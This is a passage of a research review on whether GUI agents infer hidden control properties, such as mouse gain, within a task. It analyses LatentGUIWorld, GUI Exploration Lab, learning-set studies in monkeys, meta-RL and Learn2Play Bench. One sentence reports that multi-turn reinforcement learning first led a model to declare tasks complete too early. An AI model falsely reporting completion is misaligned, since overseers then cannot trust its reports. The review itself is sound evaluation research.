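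| Ten-Choice | 28 of 50 (56%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Drag | 1 of 50 (2%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |

Gains this large would rarely come from chance in samples of this size. Some of the original failures therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on what the model could do, since the same model with the same tools did much better. Only the second of the two sentences contains a fact about the interface, but Lu and colleagues added both at once, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Two further groups of runs, each with only one of the sentences, would have shown the effect of each.

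The second sentence may have mattered more, at least on Ten-Choice. Astra already scored 100% with the ordinary cursor without being told to explore, even though it had to look behind the icons before choosing one. It seems to have known that it should look around, but it may not have realised that moving the mouse would shift the whole scene.

If that is right, the prompted scores are the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn a hidden gain, because they come closer to the conditions in the definition. They are also much better on Ten-Choice. On Drag, Astra still failed 39 of 50 episodes after the prompt told it to explore and described the kind of control to expect.

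Cues have also helped GUI agents with a simpler kind of hidden information. *Chart the Invisible* (2026) deals with targets that are out of sight until the agent scrolls. Here too, agents had the action they needed but often didn't use it, clicking a visible wrong target instead of scrolling. Marking the scrollable regions improved their choice of swipes by 17.1% and raised the task completion rate by 27.6%.

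With more specific help, models can also estimate how a control responds. In *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (2026), models adjusted optical equipment, including an interferometer and a relay of four mirrors, by watching camera images and issuing commands to the motors, without a numerical score. Given written guidance for each task, they could work out how the image responded to the motors and make deliberate changes to resolve ambiguous images. This suggests that such models can relate an action to its effect, but it does not show whether they would try to do so in an unfamiliar program without guidance.

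### Seeing one movement before making the next

An agent can't learn from a movement if it never sees the result. Many GUI agents have commands such as "click at this point" or "drag from here to there", which combine a movement with a press or a release. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues split these commands into steps, so that the agent could move, look at the new screen, and then decide whether to press, release or move again.

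Three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, were fine-tuned on demonstrations of all six tasks. The first copy had only bundled clicks and drags. The second had separate steps, but its demonstrations used a single movement each time the agent approached or carried something. The third, LatentLearner-9B, also had separate steps, and its demonstrations showed the agent exploring and correcting itself over several movements.

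| Task | Bundled actions | Separate steps, single-movement demonstrations | Separate steps, iterative demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag, ordinary cursor | 100.0% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Drag, moving view | 0.0% | 12.0% | 41.3% |
| Ten-Choice, ordinary cursor | 2.0% | 40.7% | 99.3% |
| Ten-Choice, moving view | 2.0% | 3.3% | 40.7% |
| Rotation, inner ring | 7.3% | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| Rotation, outer ring | 6.0% | 6.0% | 11.3% |
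| Average | 19.6% | 27.6% | 50.0% |

Bundling did no harm on ordinary Drag, the one task where the first screen contains everything the agent needs. On every other task, the full combination did best. Separate steps gave the model more chances to look at the screen, but alone they added only 8 points to the average. Iterative demonstrations, which showed the model how to use those chances, added another 22.4.

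The copy with bundled actions scored 2.0% on ordinary Ten-Choice, where clicking an icon at random would succeed 10% of the time. Lack of information can't explain a score below chance, so the model probably learned something unhelpful from its converted demonstrations. The comparison may overstate how much bundling alone hurts performance.

The middle column contains a little evidence of adaptation. All 4,000 of that model's demonstrations for ordinary Ten-Choice showed a single movement to the correct icon, followed by a click. Yet in 46 of its 61 successful episodes, the model made between two and ten movements. In one example, it read a message that didn't match, went on to other icons, and clicked only when it found the correct one. These 46 successes required the model to respond to what it had read. The other 15 are 10% of the 150 episodes, about as many as lucky first guesses would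 produce, so copying the demonstrations would have been enough to produce them.

These results come from one small model, and frontier agents may fail for other reasons. Kimi-K3 could already take separate steps and saw a new screenshot after every action, but it completed only 6.0% of the moving-view Drag episodes.

### Reaching the target without learning the gain

A very simple controller can succeed on a task with a hidden gain without learning anything about the gain, so success doesn't prove that an agent worked it out.

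Take a controller that always assumes a gain of 1. It looks at the distance between the shape and its target and moves the mouse by exactly that distance. If the distance is $e_0$ and the true gain is $g$, the shape moves by $g e_0$, which leaves an error of $(1-g)e_0$. The controller then does the same again with the new distance. After $n$ movements the error is

$$e_n = (1-g)^n e_0.$$

With $g = 0.5$, each movement halves the error, so a 100-pixel error shrinks to 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 and about 1.6 pixels over six movements. The controller used feedback by checking the remaining distance each time, but it did not learn the gain. If a second target appears 100 pixels away in the same episode, the controller will again move the mouse 100 pixels and stop 50 pixels short.

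Gains above 1 make the shape overshoot, but the error still shrinks as long as $g$ is below 2. Every gain in moving-view Drag and Ten-Choice lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so each movement at least halves the controller's error, and at 0.8 or 1.2 it removes 80% of it. Suppose the gain is 0.5 or 1.5, the worst case, and the shape starts 400 pixels from the pointer and 400 pixels from its outline. Four movements bring the pointer within 25 pixels of the shape's centre, which should be close enough to grab it. The controller then presses, brings the shape within about 6 pixels of the outline in six more movements, and releases it. This takes 12 actions, just within the limit for an agent that takes one action per response.

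Moving-view Drag may therefore be misclassified. Lu and colleagues assign a task the lowest level of evidence that suffices for reliable success within the action limit. If the rule above is good enough, moving-view Drag needs only the current screen at each step and belongs at $I_0$, at least when the outline is in view. Learning the gain would make the agent faster, but the agent could succeed without it. A tighter limit on movements or a wider range of gains would make the task fit its label better.

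The same calculation makes the failures look worse, because Astra and Opus 5 could have succeeded at Drag without inferring a number. They only had to keep moving the mouse by whatever distance remained, a rule any person would find quickly, but they almost never did. The low Drag scores are therefore evidence that these agents failed to notice the moving view or to keep correcting, but little evidence of whether they could have estimated a gain.

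The fixed-gain rule fails when the sign is reversed. If $g = -0.5$, the factor $1-g$ is 1.5, so the error grows with each movement, from 100 pixels to 150, then 225, and more than 1,100 after six movements. To recover, the agent has to notice that its movements are increasing the error and change direction, which means learning at least one fact about the control law.

Rotation does reverse the direction in some episodes, which makes Astra's 65.3% and 56.7% the most impressive scores in the benchmark. If about half of the episodes are reversed, a controller that always assumed the normal direction should not succeed in much more than half of them. But an agent could also succeed without learning, because a full turn brings the picture back to where it started. The agent can turn it slowly in either direction and let go when it lines up. Twelve looks would be too few to do this precisely over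 a whole turn, but Astra's code session allowed it to take more than one screenshot per response, so this strategy may have been feasible for Astra.

### The size of the first correction

An agent's response to its first unexpected result distinguishes a learner from the fixed-gain controller much better than whether it eventually reaches the target. Suppose both start by trying to move 100 pixels right, towards a target 100 pixels away. The table shows what each should do next.

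| True gain | Where the target now is | Fixed-gain controller's next movement | Learner's next movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 pixels to the right | 50 right | 100 right |
| 0.8 | 20 pixels to the right | 20 right | 25 right |
| 1.5 | 50 pixels to the left | 50 left | 33 left |
| -0.5 | 150 pixels to the right | 150 right | 300 left |

With a gain of 0.5 or 1.5, the fixed-gain controller and an ideal learner both reach the target within a few more movements, so a success rate would not distinguish them, but their second movements do. Let $\alpha$ be the size of a movement divided by the distance that remained before it. The controller has $\alpha = 1$ at every gain, while the learner has $\alpha = 1/g$. In a plot of $\alpha$ against $1/g$ over many episodes, the controller's points lie on a flat line and the learner's lie on the diagonal.

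The first correction is more useful than later ones for this purpose because the remaining distance is still large, so small errors in reading the screen or placing the pointer matter less. Every run that reaches a second movement also contributes a value, even if it goes wrong later, whereas a fifth correction exists only in runs that needed one. The method is less reliable at a gain of 0.8, where the two predictions, 20 and 25 pixels, are close enough for ordinary imprecision to hide the difference.

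Lu and colleagues calculated $\alpha$ for LatentLearner-9B on moving-view Drag, using the median over all movements in an episode in which the model was holding the shape. Across episodes, its correlation with $1/g$ was 0.610. When the gain was low, the typical $\alpha$ was 1.232, against an ideal of 1.528. When it was high, $\alpha$ was 0.755, against 0.729. A fixed-gain controller would have had 1 in both cases, so this is good evidence that the model adjusted its movements to the gain. The pattern also survived when they left out movements near the edge of what the agent could command, where $\alpha$ may be misleading. (Reinforcement learning later brought the correlation up to 0.803.)

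The figures don't show how precisely the model estimated the gain. It was trained on the same two ranges, so it may have learned to tell a slow mouse from a fast one and apply a stored correction for each. That would still be within-task adaptation, since the model has to detect which mouse it has, but it is a coarser skill than estimating a number. The median also includes the first movement while holding the shape, when the model had not yet seen how the shape would respond, so measuring only the first correction would be cleaner.

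The model also never moved the shape in 70 of the 150 episodes, which account for 70 of its 88 failures. The correlation describes the other 80 episodes, of which 62 succeeded and 18 failed. So the model usually failed because it didn't get hold of the shape, which the 41.3% success rate doesn't show. The same analysis for Astra or Opus 5 would be more informative than another table of scores.

Research on human movement has long used measures of this kind. In a standard experiment, the cursor moves at an angle to the hand, and researchers record the direction and shape of each movement. *Coexistence of two adaptation processes in a visuomotor rotation task* (2025) describes partly adapted people whose cursor movements were nearly straight but still missed the target, so counting hits would not have shown what they had learned.

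### Other tests of unknown controls

No other GUI benchmark appears to change what the controls do from one episode to the next. Liu and colleagues' paired word processors, for instance, differ only in design. Some tests outside ordinary desktop software do use unknown controls, and their results suggest that whether agents adapt depends a lot on the kind of control.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 give the agent up to seven actions without saying what any of them does. The agent also receives no objective, so it has to infer both how to play and how to win (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). *Schema* (2026), which describes a harness for these games, concludes that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments. Astra's high scores on the benchmark support this. The games proceed in turns on a coarse 64-by-64 grid, where an action usually has a clear effect and the agent doesn't have to judge distances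 in pixels. However, 25 of the games are public and their rules do not change between attempts, so a later model could have learned them in training, which weakens the test.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses HiddenGames, a collection of seven tasks from different benchmarks. In some of them, the agent has to find out which button lights which lamp or which of two blocks slides farther, and it sees two camera images after each action. A tester can calculate what a perfect reasoner would believe after every step, because the software has the starting probability of each answer and the probability of each observation if that answer were true. Unlike a score on moving-view Ten-Choice, this calculation distinguishes an agent that never collected enough evidence from one that had the evidence and, as the title puts it, answered against its own beliefs.

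The closest parallel to a scrambled control panel is a robotics study, *Show-Harness*, in which Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3.1 Pro move a robot arm with six commands, one for each direction, to put a block or a banana on a plate. They varied whether the commands had meaningful names or arbitrary symbols, and whether the model got a written explanation of their effects. With an explanation, the model did almost as well with arbitrary symbols as with meaningful names. With meaningful names and no explanation, it was less efficient but still usable. With arbitrary symbols and no explanation, it had to try each symbol, compare the images before and after, and write down what it thought the symbol did, and it succeeded in only 1 of 20 episodes.

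Only 23.3% of the effects the model wrote down were correct. If it recorded all six symbols in every episode, that is 28 out of 120, and guessing would have got about 20 right. The movements were small and in three dimensions, so they may have been harder to see than a shape sliding across a screen. But LatentGUIWorld has no equivalent of the condition with an explanation, in which the agent knows the hidden rule and everything else stays the same. The model could use the arbitrary symbols well once it knew what they meant, so it failed without the explanation because it didn't work out their meanings.

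## Whether agents can be trained on the randomisation itself

If a tester picks a new random mouse gain for each episode, an agent cannot learn the current value in training. It can still learn a routine for finding it, such as moving the mouse a little, seeing how far the shape went and scaling the next movement to match. An agent that has practised on thousands of gains could therefore do well on a new one and still be unable to learn anything else about an unfamiliar program.

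For the toolbar of ten unlabelled buttons, such a routine could be a short hand-written script that rests the pointer on each button from left to right, reads the name that appears and clicks when it finds the export function. The script would succeed on every toolbar, with as few probes as any learner could manage. It would fail every time in a program that shows names only after a right-click. An agent trained on a million toolbars may be no more flexible than the script.

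Such an agent arguably still adapts, because what it clicks depends on what it saw in that episode. It would have clicked elsewhere if the functions had been in another order. People also bring routines to new software. An office worker who hovers over unfamiliar icons because that has worked before still learns from the labels.

One can also describe the routine as another memorised procedure, only with branches. Training fixed what to do after each possible observation, and the episode merely selected the branch. A routine that has to read the buttons isn't strictly a memorised procedure, but this point about definitions doesn't answer the objection. The two readings predict the same behaviour on the next toolbar but differ on what to expect in another kind of program, so what matters is how far trained routines transfer.

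### Practice on hidden gains

The best evidence on GUI agents comes from LatentLearner-9B, a small model that Lu and colleagues trained on the LatentGUIWorld tasks. Before training, it completed 0.1% of the episodes. It was trained on 24,000 demonstrations whose actions came from rule-based scripts. Where a task had a hidden gain, the script estimated the response from the result of a movement and chose the next movement accordingly. A second model added a short written reason for each action. The demonstrations therefore already contained the routine for estimating and adjusting, and the model only had to copy it.

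Lu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to three copies of the trained model, one for each pair of tasks. Each copy practised on 5,120 episodes, half from each version of its task, attempting each one five times. The training method compares the five attempts and makes the model more likely to repeat the more successful ones.

| Task | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
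|---|---|---|
| Drag, ordinary cursor | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| Drag, moving view | 41.3% | 92.0% |
| Ten-Choice, ordinary cursor | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Ten-Choice, moving view | 40.7% | 75.3% |
| Rotation, inner ring | 11.3% | 27.3% |
| Rotation, outer ring | 11.3% | 11.3% |

A small model given this training did far better on moving-view Drag than GPT-6 Astra, which had a completion rate of 2.0% without it. The reason for Astra's low rate is unclear, but the task does not need a very large model.

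These results are hard to explain as a fixed sequence of movements. The same copy of the model handled both versions of Drag, with the same instruction and, in 100 of the 150 pairs, the same first screen. It had no way to tell which kind of mouse it had until it moved. In one recorded pair, both runs began with the same movement towards a blue rectangle. With the ordinary cursor, the pointer landed on the rectangle and the model pressed the button. With the moving view, the rectangle was still some way off, so the model moved again before pressing. Lu and colleagues chose this pair because both runs succeeded, so it doesn't show how often the model does this. But the model always took its most probable action, so the difference in its second action must come from the screen it received after the first, which makes this an example of within-task adaptation.

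Much of the improvement in Drag came from picking up the shape more often. The model now moved the shape in 145 of the 150 moving-view episodes, up from 80, and succeeded in 138, up from 62. If it had placed the shape no more reliably than before, it would have succeeded in about 112 of those 145 episodes. About two thirds of the 76 extra successes can therefore be attributed to picking up the shape more often, and the rest to placing it more reliably.

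Practice helped much less on Rotation. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs some successes. A model that succeeds 11.3% of the time fails all five attempts at an episode about 55% of the time, and five failures give the training almost no better attempt to favour. A model that succeeds 41.3% of the time fails all five only about 7% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because both versions of Rotation started at 11.3% and only one improved. A copy that practised on the outer ring alone also stayed at 11.3%. Astra, which has no reported training on the benchmark, did much better on both versions. Evidently, randomising the training does not guarantee that a model will learn the intended routine.

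### Estimating a number or telling fast from slow

On moving-view Drag, reinforcement learning also raised the correlation between the model's multiplier (its movement divided by the remaining distance) and the ideal value, $1/g$, from 0.610 to 0.803. The later figure covers many more episodes, because the model got hold of the shape more often after training. This does not explain the rise, because on the 79 episodes in which both models moved the shape, the correlation with $g$ itself strengthened from -0.591 to -0.813 (negative because a faster mouse needs smaller movements). The correlation with $1/g$ rose less, from 0.616 to 0.745, when Lu and colleagues left out cases where the target was hidden or very close, or where the ideal movement went beyond what the agent could command.

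Even the higher figure does not show that the model estimates the gain. The tests used the same two ranges as the training (0.5 to 0.8 and 1.2 to 1.5), so a model with one stored multiplier for slow mice and another for fast ones might do as well. If the gains are spread evenly over the two ranges, the ideal multiplier $1/g$ averages 1.57 for slow mice and 0.74 for fast ones. Its variance is 0.193 in total, of which 0.169 is the difference between the two averages. The correlation between this crude model's multiplier and $1/g$ is then

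$$r=\sqrt{\frac{0.169}{0.193}}\approx 0.94.$$

A model with just two settings could thus produce a higher correlation than the 0.803 that Lu and colleagues measured. A noisy version of that model would be expected to produce their figure, but so would a noisy estimator. Calculating the correlation among slow mice alone would help to distinguish these explanations, because the two-setting model would produce no correlation within that group.

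Testing a gain outside the training ranges would be more decisive. At a gain of 0.3, a model that estimates the gain should move the mouse 3.3 times the remaining distance. A model that uses its stored setting for slow mice would move it only 1.57 times that distance, so the shape would get less than halfway. A gain of 1, which is how an ordinary mouse behaves, would also be a useful test because it lies between the training ranges and both stored settings are wrong there.

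Lu and colleagues held back mostly appearance and content from training. Half of the Drag episodes used new shapes, such as stars and pentagons, and the Ten-Choice messages and Rotation background pictures were all new. This rules out some kinds of memorisation, but a new shape does not change how the mouse responds.

Lu and colleagues also tried the method outside the benchmark, training a different model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to find targets on ordinary screenshots by moving the cursor, looking and correcting. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 67.4% over five benchmarks, against 66.7% for a version trained to click straight away. This model had not practised on hidden gains, so the small advantage concerns moving and correcting in general and cannot show that the routine for hidden gains is useful elsewhere.

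### Practice on a fixed map

By contrast, the main experiments in *GUI Exploration Lab* used a single navigation graph, although its simulator can generate many. The graph is a tree with five branches leaving the first screen, and every later screen also has home and back icons. The researchers used two branches for supervised training, two for reinforcement learning and one for testing.

The supervised training data included every individual link in the test branch, that is, which icon on each screen leads to which next screen. The researchers included these links so that the agent would not have to click at random. However, the agent had not seen any multi-step route through the branch. The test therefore measures whether an agent can combine links it already knows, without having to discover anything about the graph.

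They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three stages. It first learned to imitate recorded clicks through supervised training. Single-turn reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the right next click from a point on a recorded route. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, it navigated by itself and earned a reward only for reaching the target screen.

| Training | Next click, training branches | Next click, test branch | Reaches target, one attempt | Reaches target, within five attempts |
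|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 98.9% | 55.5% | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| Single-turn | 97.6% | 63.1% | 17.2% | 22.3% |
| Multi-turn | 67.3% | 63.3% | 17.5% | 25.2% |

The last two columns come from 2,162 live tasks in the test branch. The supervised agent recalled the recorded routes almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Both kinds of reinforcement learning improved results on new routes. With one attempt, multi-turn training beat single-turn training by only a quarter of a percentage point, or about five tasks. Its advantage is clearer with five attempts and on the longest routes. On seven-step routes, the multi-turn agent succeeded on the first attempt 2.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the single-turn agent and 0.3% for the supervised one.

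The recorded runs suggest that the multi-turn agent had learned to go back after a wrong turn, which would be useful on any graph. In one run, it opened the wrong screen, recognised the mistake, went back and chose the right icon. On the same task, the supervised agent ended up clicking an empty part of the screen until its steps ran out. But multi-turn training also taught the model at first to declare the task complete too early. This stopped only after the researchers restricted its actions mostly to clicking.

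They also changed the surface of the simulated program. The table gives the multi-turn agent's accuracy on multi-step routes, measured against recorded screens:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| Extra icons that do nothing useful | 27.1% |
| Icons in new positions | 20.7% |
| New names for the icons | 6.7% |
| New pictures on the icons | 7.5% |

The other two agents did no better than this with moved or extra icons, and about as badly with new names and pictures. An agent that had memorised which picture leads where would fail in this way. However, new pictures made almost no difference to tasks that needed a single click (69.9% before and 70.6% after), which does not entirely fit this pattern. As in GUI-Perturbed, the agent could not click an icon to see where it led, so these scores do not show whether it could have relearned the map.

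Some of the benefit may carry over to real software. The researchers trained each model on another 24,000 examples from real interfaces and tested it on AndroidWorld. The model with multi-turn practice in the simulator completed 18 of the 116 tasks (15.5%), and a model with no simulator training completed 14 (12.1%). Chance could easily produce this difference.

### Learning to learn

Psychologists faced the same problem with monkeys. In 1949 Harry Harlow showed rhesus monkeys two objects, one of which had food under it. The monkey chose between the same two objects for a few trials, while their positions varied, and then got a new pair. As Medin (1972) explains in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, the monkey can only guess on the first trial with each pair. That trial serves as a probe for which object has the food, and a monkey that learns nothing from it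 will be right half of the time on the second trial.

The monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first eight pairs, and on more than 90% in the last 112 of the 344 pairs. They could not have memorised the answers, because every pair was new. Nor were they just getting used to the apparatus, because they had already practised moving objects for food. They had learned to stay with an object that had food under it and otherwise to switch. *Structure learning in action* distinguishes two kinds of learning here. Over hundreds of pairs the monkeys learned the structure of the task, which is that one object in each pair is always rewarded, so within a pair they only had to learn which one.

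Harlow concluded that the monkeys had a "generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem". Medin reviews later experiments which found that the ability was less general than that. Three monkeys that had practised on 168 colour problems fell back to chance on the second trial when the problems switched to shape, although they then improved faster than they had with colour. Practice with pairs also helped monkeys with reversal problems, in which the food moves to the other object partway through, but the transfer was incomplete even though the same rule solves both kinds of problem. Chimpanzees that had practised reversals on a single pair did well on new pairs immediately.

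Medin thought that the monkeys might not need an abstract rule. On his account, a monkey that has seen many rewarded objects comes to expect food from objects of that sort. This expectation draws its attention to the two objects and away from irrelevant cues such as left and right, so one trial is enough to sway its choice. The monkey would then have learned mainly an expectation about food, rather than how to learn. Both accounts fit the rise from 52% to over 90%, so testing more new pairs of the same kind could not have decided between them.

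What the monkeys practised on mattered more than how long they practised. In one experiment, 2,000 trials on six fixed problems gave them no advantage on new pairs. In another, five monkeys practised with only four objects, but saw them in every combination and with the rewarded object changing. They did very well on new pairs immediately. This looks much like the difference between training on a fixed navigation graph and on one that the tester keeps redrawing. The number of pairs may also matter. *Going back to "basics"* (Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) mentions pigeons that reached only about 60% on the second trial, but they had trained on 120 pairs rather than 344.

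Machine learning researchers later produced the effect on purpose. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network with an internal memory on a stream of randomly drawn problems. They kept the memory throughout each problem and cleared it before the next. Training changed the weights slowly over many problems, while the memory held information about the current one. Because the reward covered the whole problem, the network got more reward by exploring early and using the results later. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that nobody has to program the balance between exploring and exploiting, because it follows from the reward.

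In one test the network faced ten slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, and had 100 pulls. Pulling at random earned 49.9 points on average. The Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for such problems, earned 82.8, and the trained network earned 83.5. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network fell behind the Gittins index, earning 438.9 points to its 463.7. The network plainly learned about each new set of machines, but Duan and colleagues drew the test problems from the same distribution as the training problems, as Lu and colleagues did when they measured their gains.

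Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, say that such a network acquires a second learning procedure, separate from the one that trained it and "configured to exploit structure in the training domain". That description supports both readings of a trained routine. The network has a real learning procedure, but the procedure is fast because it relies on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere.

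DeepMind's Alchemy shows that randomised practice can also fail to produce such a procedure. The game keeps redrawing its hidden chemistry, but some principles never change. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects, whatever those effects are, so a player who knows this can learn about both by trying one. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on a simplified version without graphics for a billion episodes, or about 6,000 for each possible chemistry. The agent had almost certainly met every test chemistry during training, but it still scored little better than a heuristic that applies potions at random.

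Wang and colleagues found that the agent used as many potions in the last trial as in the first, even though its actions had revealed enough to work out the current chemistry. A statistical model that ignored the opposite pairs also predicted its choices better than one that used them. When the researchers told the agent the chemistry, its score rose almost to that of the ideal learner, so it could use the chemistry but had not learned to infer it. Another agent was also trained to predict features of the game, such as how many potions of each colour were present. It came close to the ideal score in the simplified game without being told anything during the test. The same random draws can therefore produce an agent that learns or one that plays almost at random, depending on other details of the training.

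Researchers have since used Alchemy to test general-purpose models as well. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) uses a text version and, in most experiments, clears the model's context after each episode. Clearing the context removes what the model learned about the last chemistry, but not any general routine for experimenting that it learned in training.

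### New values, new combinations and new kinds of rule

The word "new" covers several differences between practice and test, and they support different conclusions. With a hidden mouse response, they might look like this:

| What is new | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| The value | Training covers gains from 0.5 to 0.8, and the test uses a fresh draw from that range | The agent found out something about the current value during the episode |
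| The combination | Training always uses the same gain in both directions, and the test uses 0.6 horizontally and 1.4 vertically | The agent can apply parts of its routine separately |
| The kind of rule | In training the mouse sets the shape's position, and in the test it sets the shape's speed | The agent can work out a response that its practised routine does not cover |

Testing an agent on a new value rules out a memorised answer if the agent must find out something about that value to succeed, but it does not rule out a routine built for that family of values. This applies to Lu and colleagues' results after training and to the slot machines. A value outside the training range is a harder test of the same kind, because it distinguishes an agent that estimates the value from one that has only a few stored settings.

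The combination in the table would be easy to add to LatentGUIWorld. Lu and colleagues define the hidden gain in Drag as separate horizontal and vertical numbers, but always set them equal. If the shape has to go 100 pixels right and 100 pixels up, with a horizontal gain of 0.6 and a vertical gain of 1.4, the mouse should move about 167 pixels right and 71 up. An agent that learned a single multiplier from a horizontal movement would move the mouse 167 pixels both ways, and the shape would rise 233 pixels. Each further correction with that multiplier would increase the vertical error. Success would show that the agent treats the two directions as separate unknowns, which it never had to do in training.

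*GUI Exploration Lab* also tests new combinations by using new routes made of known links. Since the agent already knew the links, its successes on these routes are evidence more of planning with stored facts than of learning. A new combination can test adaptation only if it includes something hidden.

A new kind of rule is the fairest test of the objection, because the practised routine stops working. For example, if the mouse sets the shape's speed, the shape keeps drifting after the hand stops, and scaling the next movement by $1/g$ does not help. The agent has to notice that its usual description of a mouse is wrong and find another. No one appears to have published such a test of a GUI agent trained on randomised controls. The closest evidence comes from the monkeys that moved from colour to shape. They started again from chance but learned faster than before, which a single test straight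 after the switch would not have shown. This suggests measuring how fast the agent improves as well as its first score.

Whether a kind of rule is new depends on what the agent has practised, so randomisation loses the advantage of requiring no knowledge of the training data. To conclude that an agent coped with an unfamiliar kind of rule, the tester has to know, or have good reason to believe, that training did not include that kind. The record of training on the benchmark is public for Lu and colleagues' own model, but usually not for a commercial model.

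Scores that look comparable can therefore mean different things. The small model's 92.0% on moving-view Drag came after thousands of practice episodes with the same rule and the same gains. Astra's 65.3% on inner-ring Rotation is lower, but it may be better evidence of a general ability to learn controls, if OpenAI did not train it on similar puzzles. Lu and colleagues have also published their benchmark and code, so developers can now train on the whole family of tasks. If a later model scores 90% on fresh draws, that will show it can find a gain, but testing whether it can learn an unfamiliar control would require a rule from outside the benchmark.

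## Whether learning carries over to later tasks

If a test randomises every hidden property again before each episode, facts the agent learned earlier no longer apply, so the test can't show whether the agent retains facts from one task to the next. The agent may still get better at searching, but flat performance across these episodes isn't evidence that it forgets.

Repeating an identical task has a different weakness, because an agent can succeed by replaying what worked before without understanding the task. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play the same text game several times in a row and try to improve. Between games, its own method rewrites the agent's prompt and logs which actions worked in which situations. It was the only method tested that won two of the games. But because nothing changes between attempts, the log can serve as a walkthrough.

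A tester can tell whether an agent has learned a rule or is replaying a sequence by keeping the rule and changing other details. On the toolbar of ten unlabelled buttons, for example, the rule could be that the functions always keep the same circular order. The table shows the average performance of an agent that has found the export button once and has to find it again.

| What the agent kept | Same toolbar | Same order, random starting point | New random order |
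|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 probes | 5.5 probes | 5.5 probes |
| The place of its last click, which it repeats | Correct with no probes | Correct 10% of the time | Correct 10% of the time |
| The order of the functions | Correct with at most 1 probe | Correct with 1 probe | 5.5 probes, if it checks before clicking |

When the toolbar is unchanged, an agent that repeats its earlier click does as well as one that learned the order. Knowing the old order doesn't help on a completely new toolbar. Of these resampling schedules, only the random starting point lets an agent that learned the order do better than one that repeats its click.

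### Measuring improvement in Learn2Play Bench

Learn2Play Bench, the set of 20 text games with made-up rules, uses two of these schedules. Ten games are fixed, so the player meets the same instance in every episode. In Dungeon, for example, a player can memorise where the keys and hazards are. The other ten are re-shuffled, so the visible situation changes but the core rule stays the same. In Poisoner, for example, the player serves dishes to a king whose menu changes but whose tastes don't.

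In every game, the software describes the situation in words and lists the valid actions, and the agent picks one. An agent plays five episodes of each of the 15 normal games and ten of each of the five harder ones, and repeats the whole sequence in three independent trials. The model's weights never change, so anything the agent carries over must be in its context or its files.

Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark, convert each score to a percentage of a reference score, usually the best possible one, and report four measures. Max is the highest score in a trial, averaged over trials. Mean is the average over all episodes. If $y_t$ is the score in episode $t$ (averaged over trials) and $T$ is the number of episodes, the *learning gain* is the average of the last $k$ scores minus the average of the first $k$:

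$$\mathrm{LG}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_t-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} y_t,\qquad k=\min\left(3,\lfloor T/2\rfloor\right).$$

$k$ is therefore 2 in a five-episode game and 3 in a ten-episode game. The *learning slope* is the slope of the best-fit straight line through the scores, in points per episode.

Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 40 and 60 in five episodes. Its learning gain is the average of 40 and 60 minus the average of 20 and 30, or 50 − 25 = 25. For the slope, count the episodes from the middle one, as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2:

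$$\mathrm{LS}=\frac{(-2)(20)+(-1)(30)+(0)(50)+(1)(40)+(2)(60)}{4+1+0+1+4}=\frac{90}{10}=9.$$

Two other made-up agents show how the measures can mislead:

| Agent | Scores | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns gradually | 20, 30, 50, 40, 60 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 9 |
| Learns at once | 20, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 52 | 20 | 8 |
| Knew the game already | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

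An agent that learns everything from its first episode has a lower gain and slope than one that takes five episodes to reach the same level, so both measures need to be read together with the mean. They also describe only the shape of the curve, and a curve can rise for reasons other than learning.

### Which models improved

Li and colleagues ran eleven models in the same harness, a coding tool called OpenCode, which let the agents keep files and run programs between moves. These are six of the results, with the five harder games counting for half of the total:

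| Model | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | +4.24 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.83 |

Opus 5.5 scored highest and Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. Qwen's 2.2-point lead over Opus in learning gain could easily be chance, because the standard deviation across trials was about four points for both models. The gap between GPT-5 Mini and the leaders is much too large to be chance.

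The harness mattered about as much as the choice among the stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol's learning gain was 14.5 points in OpenCode and 22.2 in Codex, its developer's own tool. Opus 5 gained 21.3 points in OpenCode and 27.1 in Claude Code. Each comparison uses the same model and games, so the differences come from how each harness lets the model act and manage what it has seen.

The best evidence of learning comes from a control run. Li and colleagues gave Kimi K3 a simpler harness and ran it twice, once with the dialogue erased after every episode and once with the full record of earlier episodes in the prompt. Kimi K3's learning gain was +0.3 without the records and +16.9 with them. The number of attempts was the same, so retries can't explain the difference. For Opus 5, the gain was −5.1 without the records and +11.4 with them.

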